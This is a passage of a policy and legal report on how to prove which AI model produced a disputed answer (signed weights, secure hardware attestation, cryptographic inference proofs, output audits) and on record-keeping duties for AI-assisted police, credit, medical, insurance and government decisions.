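The simplest way to identify a model is for its developer to hash the weights file and sign the hash. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. Anyone with the file can check that the developer released it, and hashing takes minutes even for a very large model.

A server can hold a signed model file and still use another model to answer questions. The signature also doesn't cover the supplier's instructions or settings. For a closed model, nobody outside the company has the file to check, though the company could still publish the file's hash and be held to it later.

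### Secure hardware

Some processors support attestation, which lets an outsider check which software they loaded. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The outsider compares this measurement with the expected one. To cover the flood report, the attested program would also have to check the hash of the weights as it loaded them, then sign each prompt and answer with a key that exists only inside the protected machine.

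*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with confidential computing on and off. Confidential computing reduced output by about 1–3% when they configured the software well, and by 30–40% in standard configurations. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in the confidential computing business, and they measured speed but not security.

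Results on Nvidia's older H100 chip vary more. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that throughput fell 4–8%, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that users waited about 21–30% longer for answers.

Anyone relying on attestation has to trust the chip makers and the design of the protected area. Physical access is the main weakness. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that the H100's declared protection does not extend to sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors by tapping the connection to the memory. This is a problem for the homeowner because the machine sits in a building run by the supplier or its cloud provider. But a supplier is unlikely to mount such an attack over one house, and a judge could reasonably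 accept the attestation unless there were signs of tampering.

Companies often adopt this hardware to keep data secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to show that only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' data. A supplier that already uses the hardware this way could keep the attestation reports with its logs at little extra cost.

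### Cryptographic proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights. As the model runs, the prover records every intermediate value and expresses the calculation as equations. It then produces a proof that the values satisfy the equations for this prompt, these weights and this answer. The checker's random challenges would almost certainly expose a false calculation, and the checker doesn't need the weights.

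Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 system that took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

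Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Proving uses about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proof keeps the weights secret.

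FlashProve checks less than a court might assume. According to Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a proof covers only one token by default, the most probable next one. An optional mode covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if somebody cuts a reply short, what remains still passes as a shorter reply. Its 1,024-token window would be too small for many research prompts, which contain several retrieved passages.

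Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. It proved 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one chip, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but the cost is trivial compared with an hour of a lawyer's time. Since the calculation is exact, a supplier that kept the weights, the prompt and the random seed should be able to wait for a lawsuit and prove only the disputed answer. The proofs are large, at 106 to 477 megabytes, and provide no secrecy. About 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

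Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary rounded arithmetic is too irregular for exact equations. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same most probable token as the ordinary version at only 86.3% of positions. A supplier that served the ordinary version in April can't use a proof about the whole-number version to show what it served. Song's system is meant to avoid this problem by proving that ordinary arithmetic was correct within set rounding limits, but one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

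Some methods need less computation because they check only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals a few. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with the 2024 system. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports one run of a sampling method on a model ten times that size. These checks could miss a small cheat, so they suit an auditor who can impose a penalty better than a court that has to decide about one answer.

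A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider could choose weights that make a model with the advertised design and size behave like a much smaller one, and the proof would still pass. The proof ties the answer to a fingerprint, so somebody still has to tie the fingerprint to the named model, ideally with the developer's signature. The software may also contain errors. FlashProve's team proved its protocol correct with a proof-checking program, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

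### Checking a sample of outputs

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can re-run old answers. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that works even if the two machines round differently:

1. The provider records the random seed that it used to choose the words.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the recorded answer into the trusted copy, which takes much less time than writing the answer again.
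3. At each position, the auditor uses the same seed to work out which token the trusted copy would have chosen.
4. A match scores zero. A mismatch scores the margin by which the trusted copy preferred its own token.

Honest providers matched on more than 98% of tokens, and their mismatches were usually near-ties between candidate tokens. The method detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different chips, the method missed some of the smallest changes to one of the three models. The method adds no overhead for the provider, but the auditor needs the weights, so only the developer or someone the developer gives access to can audit a closed model.

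One sentence about a flood zone contains too few tokens for this test, although the full report might have enough. If a cheaper model would have written exactly the same report, no test of the text can identify which model wrote it.

An outsider without the weights can compare the service's answers with those of the official service, as *KBF* proposes, or look for answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. *API-TAIL* (2026) takes the second approach. It also warns that if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, no single response reveals the substitution.

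A court can therefore use sampling to learn about the provider's usual practice. Suppose a provider diverts 5% of requests to a cheaper model and an auditor can recognise each diverted answer. A random sample of 60 requests would have a 0.95^60, or about 5%, chance of containing no diverted answers. A clean sample is good evidence that the provider doesn't divert requests often, but weaker evidence that the answer from 14 April wasn't diverted.

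### Repeating an answer and validating a method

Suppose the assistant always reads a badly printed 2026 as 2024. Every replay would match the log and give the wrong date. A matching replay helps to show which system produced an answer and that nobody edited it afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the system is usually right.

A system whose answers vary can still pass an accuracy test. Suppose the supplier tests 500 addresses ten times each and finds 100 wrong dates in 5,000 answers, an error rate of 2%. The wrong dates might all come from ten addresses that the assistant gets wrong every time, so asking again would never help. Or they might come from 100 addresses that it gets wrong once in ten tries. In that case, asking three times and taking the majority answer would cut the error rate to about 0.6%. A court should therefore ask for the results of the repeated runs as well as the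 average.

The American tests for admitting evidence require validation, but none requires a system to give the same answer twice. Rule 901(b)(9) requires a process that "produces an accurate result", Rule 702 requires a reliable method that the expert has reliably applied, and the *Daubert* factors include testing and the error rate. The judge in *Weber* did count variation in Copilot's answers against it, but under the draft note to Rule 707 an audit would be acceptable in place of an identical repeat.

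Repetition does help show whether the method was reliably applied in this case. Suppose the owner's expert runs the logged prompt 1,000 times on the April version, and the answer is 2026 in 990 runs and 2024 in ten. The assistant's usual reading of the page then supports the owner, and the insurer relied on a rare error. If all 1,000 runs give 2024, it becomes more believable that the log recorded the answer accurately, but the date could still be wrong. A few differences in wording between the new answers and the logged one would not suggest that anyone had altered the log.

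### When the model has been retired

AI companies withdraw old models from sale, often within a year or two, and a lawsuit can easily last longer. But withdrawing a model does not delete the file containing its weights, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

In an American federal civil case, Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party inspect and test the other's electronic records, and Rule 45 extends this to non-parties by subpoena. A judge could order the model company to run the April version many times on the logged prompt, and also on a set of addresses with known flood-zone dates. A neutral expert could supervise on the company's premises, under a protective order like the one in *Pickett*, so the weights never leave the building. The work is feasible, since the comparison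 runs for FlashProve needed only eight H100 chips to serve a 400-billion-parameter model.

But the owner should ask the court early to order the insurer, the supplier and the model company to preserve the records and the weights. Courts have made broader orders. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it for copyright infringement wanted them.

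If the weights are gone, the best substitute is any accuracy test the supplier ran on the April version before retiring it. Results from its successor are weak evidence, because the newer model may correctly read the county's page that the April version misread. The judge could also find that the insurer has not shown a reliable method and exclude the sentence.

Penalties are harder to justify. Rule 37(e) applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information for a lawsuit and the lost information can't be replaced. The judge may then order measures to cure the harm, but may tell jurors to presume the information was unfavourable only if the party meant to keep it from the other side. The insurer never had the weights of a rented model, so it could hardly have preserved them. But it had the log and could have saved it when the owner first complained.

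Judges also weigh the burden of a request against what is at stake. A judge would probably refuse to order a retired model restored over a modest flood claim when the county can certify the date its map took effect. The balance would be different if the same model had helped send someone to prison.

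## Record-keeping duties in public, credit, medical and police decisions

The flood owner can ask a judge for the log because she sued. Most people who lose a benefit or are refused a loan never sue. Whether anyone can check such a decision later depends on which records the law required the decision-maker to make and keep. Several recent laws address AI specifically, but the rules that would most help an affected person are decades old.

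### Police reports

A police report often settles a case before any trial, because prosecutors use it to choose the charges and most defendants plead guilty. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first draft of the report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide*, the camera's audio uploads when the officer stops recording, software transcribes it, and five minutes later the officer can generate a narrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that the program uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from the spoken words, not the video. It leaves bracketed placeholders for the officer to resolve.

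Police reports drafted from audio alone can contain errors. When police in Heber City, Utah, tested report-writing software, it produced a report saying an officer had turned into a frog, because the film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Any officer would delete that sentence, but a wrong name or a misheard "didn't" is easier to miss.

EFF found that Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports from audio, did not save its drafts. The officer pasted the text into the report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. Nobody could later tell which sentences the software had written, or whether a second attempt had interpreted the same audio differently. Axon replied, as quoted in *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, that police have always saved only the final, approved report. It added that an unalterable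 audit trail records each use of the program.

The comparison with ordinary reports is weak because an officer who rewrites his own paragraph wrote both versions, whereas when he edits a paragraph written by Draft One, the deleted version is the only evidence of which statements the machine originated. Axon's audit trail records that someone used the program on a report, but not what the program wrote.

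California's Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, requires a disclosure on every page of a police report that AI helped to write, as Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* explains. The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, according to the bill digest published by the news organisation CalMatters. Its audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and, according to a California State Senate press release, the video or audio that the report relied on. A department can't comply by using Draft One as EFF described it, so either Axon or the department must save the first draft.

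Utah passed its disclosure law earlier in 2025 than California did, although Gov1's article calls California the first state to require disclosure. Utah's law required a disclaimer and the author's certification that he had checked the report, but it did not require anyone to keep the draft. Keeping the draft is the more useful requirement. If the software wrote that a driver admitted to "two beers" and the signed report has "several beers", a defence lawyer with both versions can ask the officer about the change. The California law prevents her from treating the draft as the officer's own earlier statement, which is fair, since he didn't write it.

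However, an officer who generates three drafts and pastes in the third apparently has to keep only the first, because an analysis by the California Legislature defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by AI". The law also requires the footage to be identified only as a whole, so a lawyer with an hour of video has to find the moment behind each sentence. The digest mentions no new right for defendants to see these records, so they have to get them through the ordinary exchange of evidence in a criminal case. Others can use EFF's sample wording to request Draft One reports and usage logs under public records laws.

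### Logs and explanations in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that lenders use to score applicants and public bodies use to decide on benefits. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor their operation. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the match.

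The German appliedAI Institute notes that, for other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A benefits system's log of times, error codes and version numbers might well comply, but it would not show which document the system had misread.

Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26, which activeMind.legal reproduces, sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months is short, because a policyholder often has a year or more to sue. If the minimum applied to the flood search of 14 April, the insurer could delete the log in mid-October.

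None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the start date for uses such as credit, benefits and policing moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, it moved back a year to 2 August 2028. Under the amended EU AI Act, systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that installs a scoring system before December 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to keep the Act's logs.

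Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a person refused a benefit today probably can't use it. Even then, the person will receive an explanation but not the log, which the organisation will keep. Regulators can demand documentation, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain it through regulators.

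The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gives some people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. In February 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-203/22 that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the company could show how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

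That suggestion resembles the replacement test, in which an expert changes a fact in the source and runs the model again. The word "actually" also means that, to comply, a company needs some record of the decision, because a plausible reason written after the complaint arrives does not explain what happened. Yet the GDPR sets no minimum time for keeping that record, and it requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.

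The right is also limited to decisions that a machine makes alone, although the Court held in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right might not cover a decision by a claims handler who first read the assistant's report, unless the owner could show that the handler had simply followed it.

### Refusals of credit

American lenders have had to explain credit denials since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must tell her within 30 days, and must either give the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the ones the lender actually used, so it is not enough to say that she did not reach the qualifying score. The lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months.

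A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report to name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. She never sees the lender's model, but she can find out whether the report listed somebody else's unpaid debt, which is probably what she needs in most cases.

These rules suit scoring models with a fixed list of inputs, where an analyst can calculate which inputs lowered the score. They fit less well when an AI agent reads two years of bank statements and gives "irregular income" as its reason for refusing credit. That phrase may describe what caused the refusal, or the model may have produced it afterwards, as models sometimes do with citations. A lender that sends this reason to the applicant without testing it can't be sure it is the real one.

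### Medicines and health plans

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic records since 1997 under 21 CFR Part 11. The regulation covers records that drug makers and clinical researchers must keep, such as laboratory results for a batch of tablets. The system must keep a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not hide the earlier value. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let FDA inspectors copy it. It must also validate the system. Each electronic signature must show who signed, when, and for what purpose, such as review or approval. In 2003 the agency announced that it would enforce some of these requirements more selectively, but other FDA rules still require trustworthy records.

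For nearly three decades, a regulated industry has kept the kind of edit history that Draft One lacked. Part 11 would not by itself solve the problem of machine-generated claims, because its audit trail, like a signed log, can't show whether an entry was correct.

A less famous rule, a Labor Department regulation from 2000, comes closest to requiring the disclosure of provenance. It applies when an employer's health plan, the source of most private coverage in the United States, refuses to pay. The patient can ask for free copies of every document the plan relied on, considered or generated while deciding. In the case of the health insurer whose AI agent read 60 studies and cited four, the patient could ask for all 60. The agent's retrieval log is arguably also something the plan generated while deciding, though the regulation predates AI agents and a plan might contest this. The regulation's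 weakness is that it covers existing documents and doesn't specifically require a plan to create a retrieval log.

### Government agencies

A court reviewing a federal agency's decision looks at the record that the agency had before it when it decided. In the leading case, Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe (1971), about a motorway through a Memphis park, the Supreme Court would not accept statements that officials had written for the lawsuit as a substitute for that record. In Ohio Bell v. Public Utilities Commission (1937), a state commission had valued a telephone company's property using price trends from sources that it did not put in evidence. The Court held that this denied the company a fair hearing because it had no chance to see or rebut those sources.

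Both rulings apply easily to AI. A benefits officer who relied on an assistant's statement about an applicant's medical history could not later justify the decision by finding a document that agreed with the statement. But the agency compiles the record and normally leaves out internal drafts and deliberations, so it could treat the assistant's summary as a working paper and file only the original documents. The applicant would then receive 300 pages of medical notes, with no sign that the officer had relied on a one-paragraph summary of them.

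### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and never enforced it. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law, a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement, and the legislature then replaced the law by votes of 57–6 and 34–1, according to LawFuel. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

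The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that process personal data and "materially influence" decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, health care and public services. If such a decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the tool used. The organisation must keep records of its compliance for three years.

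The best provision covers the human review that the person can request after a refusal. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. In a flood dispute, the reviewer would have to open the county's page instead of rereading the report.

The law has wide exceptions. It doesn't cover tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Organisations may withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they have done so, and must offer human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". Most health care providers and health insurers are exempt. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, usually after giving the organisation 60 days to fix the violation, and the law creates no new right to sue.

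### How the rules compare

| Rule | What must be recorded | Are the sources included? | Kept for | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California police reports | First AI draft, user, footage | The footage, not the moment behind each sentence | As long as the report | Prosecutors and defence in a criminal case |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Events useful for monitoring | Specified only for biometric identification | At least 6 months | Regulators; the person gets an explanation |
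| US credit refusals | Application, information used, notice | Yes, as the information used | 25 months | Regulators; the applicant gets reasons and her credit report |
| FDA Part 11 | Every entry, change and deletion | Only if another rule requires them | As long as the record | FDA inspectors |
| US employer health plans | Claims and appeals, under related rules | Yes, including documents the plan did not rely on | At least 6 years, under related rules | The patient, on request |
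| US federal agency decisions | Material before the agency | Yes, though often without internal papers | Varies by agency | The court and the challenger |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Proof of compliance, such as version numbers | Types and sources of personal data | 3 years | Attorney general; the consumer gets a summary |

The newer laws mostly require facts about the system, while the older ones require the evidence behind the decision. A person with a grievance usually needs the evidence, because anyone can read the page the system relied on and notice, for example, that it describes a different house. A version number is useful for testing the model, which few people who lose a claim can afford to do. None of these rules requires a link between each statement and its source.

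### Objections

Supporters of AI report-writing point to the time that police officers save, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025). Saving drafts automatically takes no officer time, and the measurements of signed logs suggest that storing a record costs almost nothing. The expense comes from finding records, checking them for other people's data and answering requests. Lawmakers can limit this expense, as Colorado does, by requiring individual disclosure only after a decision that goes against someone.

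The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a full log of a benefit decision may contain medical notes, bank details and the names of relatives, and a breach could expose thousands of people. European law has both a minimum retention period for AI logs and a general duty to delete. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full record of every refusal until the time for a challenge has run out, and to delete most records of successful claims much sooner. A sample of those would still be needed to check whether the system treats similar people alike.

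**Trade secrets.** Colorado lets the organisation decide what is secret, while the Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests. The European approach is better because a company has an incentive to call an embarrassing record a secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim against their school district because they had no way to check the scores that a vendor's secret software had given them. Most of a provenance record is also not very secret. A supplier might reasonably protect its standing instructions to the model, but hardly the fact that its software opened a county web page.

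The best objection to these duties is that nobody reads the logs. According to an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Regulators may not be checking either. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and assumed that the new law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

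In 2005 FDA inspectors found that chemists at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had altered test results so that failing products passed. The quality department had not been reviewing the audit trails. The company recalled everything it made. Inspectors could still use the records to reconstruct what had happened, so even an unread log had some value once someone with a reason to look could see it. In the Horizon cases, the sub-postmasters had the strongest reason to look, but they had no access to the records of the software's faults. Giving affected people a right to see the records therefore does more good than requiring more things to be logged.

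### The flood insurer's duties

Almost none of the AI laws would apply to the insurer. The AI Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims on a house policy. Colorado's law treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to an existing state statute on algorithms and outside data. That statute concerns unfair discrimination, not the accuracy of a flood date. The state's insurance commissioner may write new disclosure rules for insurers, so this could change. Without Colorado's exemption, the insurer would argue that the assistant only summarised documents for a human. The owner would answer that the report classified her house as inside zone AE and that the refusal followed from it.

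Ordinary claims-handling rules are more demanding. In California, an insurer's claim file must contain all the documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim, in enough detail for someone to reconstruct the events and their dates. The insurer must keep the file for the current year and the four before it, and state examiners can inspect it. An insurer that refuses a claim must give the factual and legal basis for each reason. Many other states have similar rules.

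The assistant's report is plainly a work paper. The log is less clearly one, because it is stored on the supplier's computers and an insurer might argue that it never had the log. That argument would be weak if the refusal depended on a search that only the log can reconstruct. The handler could avoid the question by exporting the log and both county pages into the claim file on 14 April, which would take her a few minutes.

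The letter to the owner matters at least as much. If it names the county's notice, quotes the date and encloses a copy, she can compare the notice with what she knows about the new map. She can't do that if the letter says only that "our review found the property in zone AE." If the year on the notice was a typing error, a fuller letter would have let her ask the county in April to correct it, before she or the insurer had paid a lawyer.
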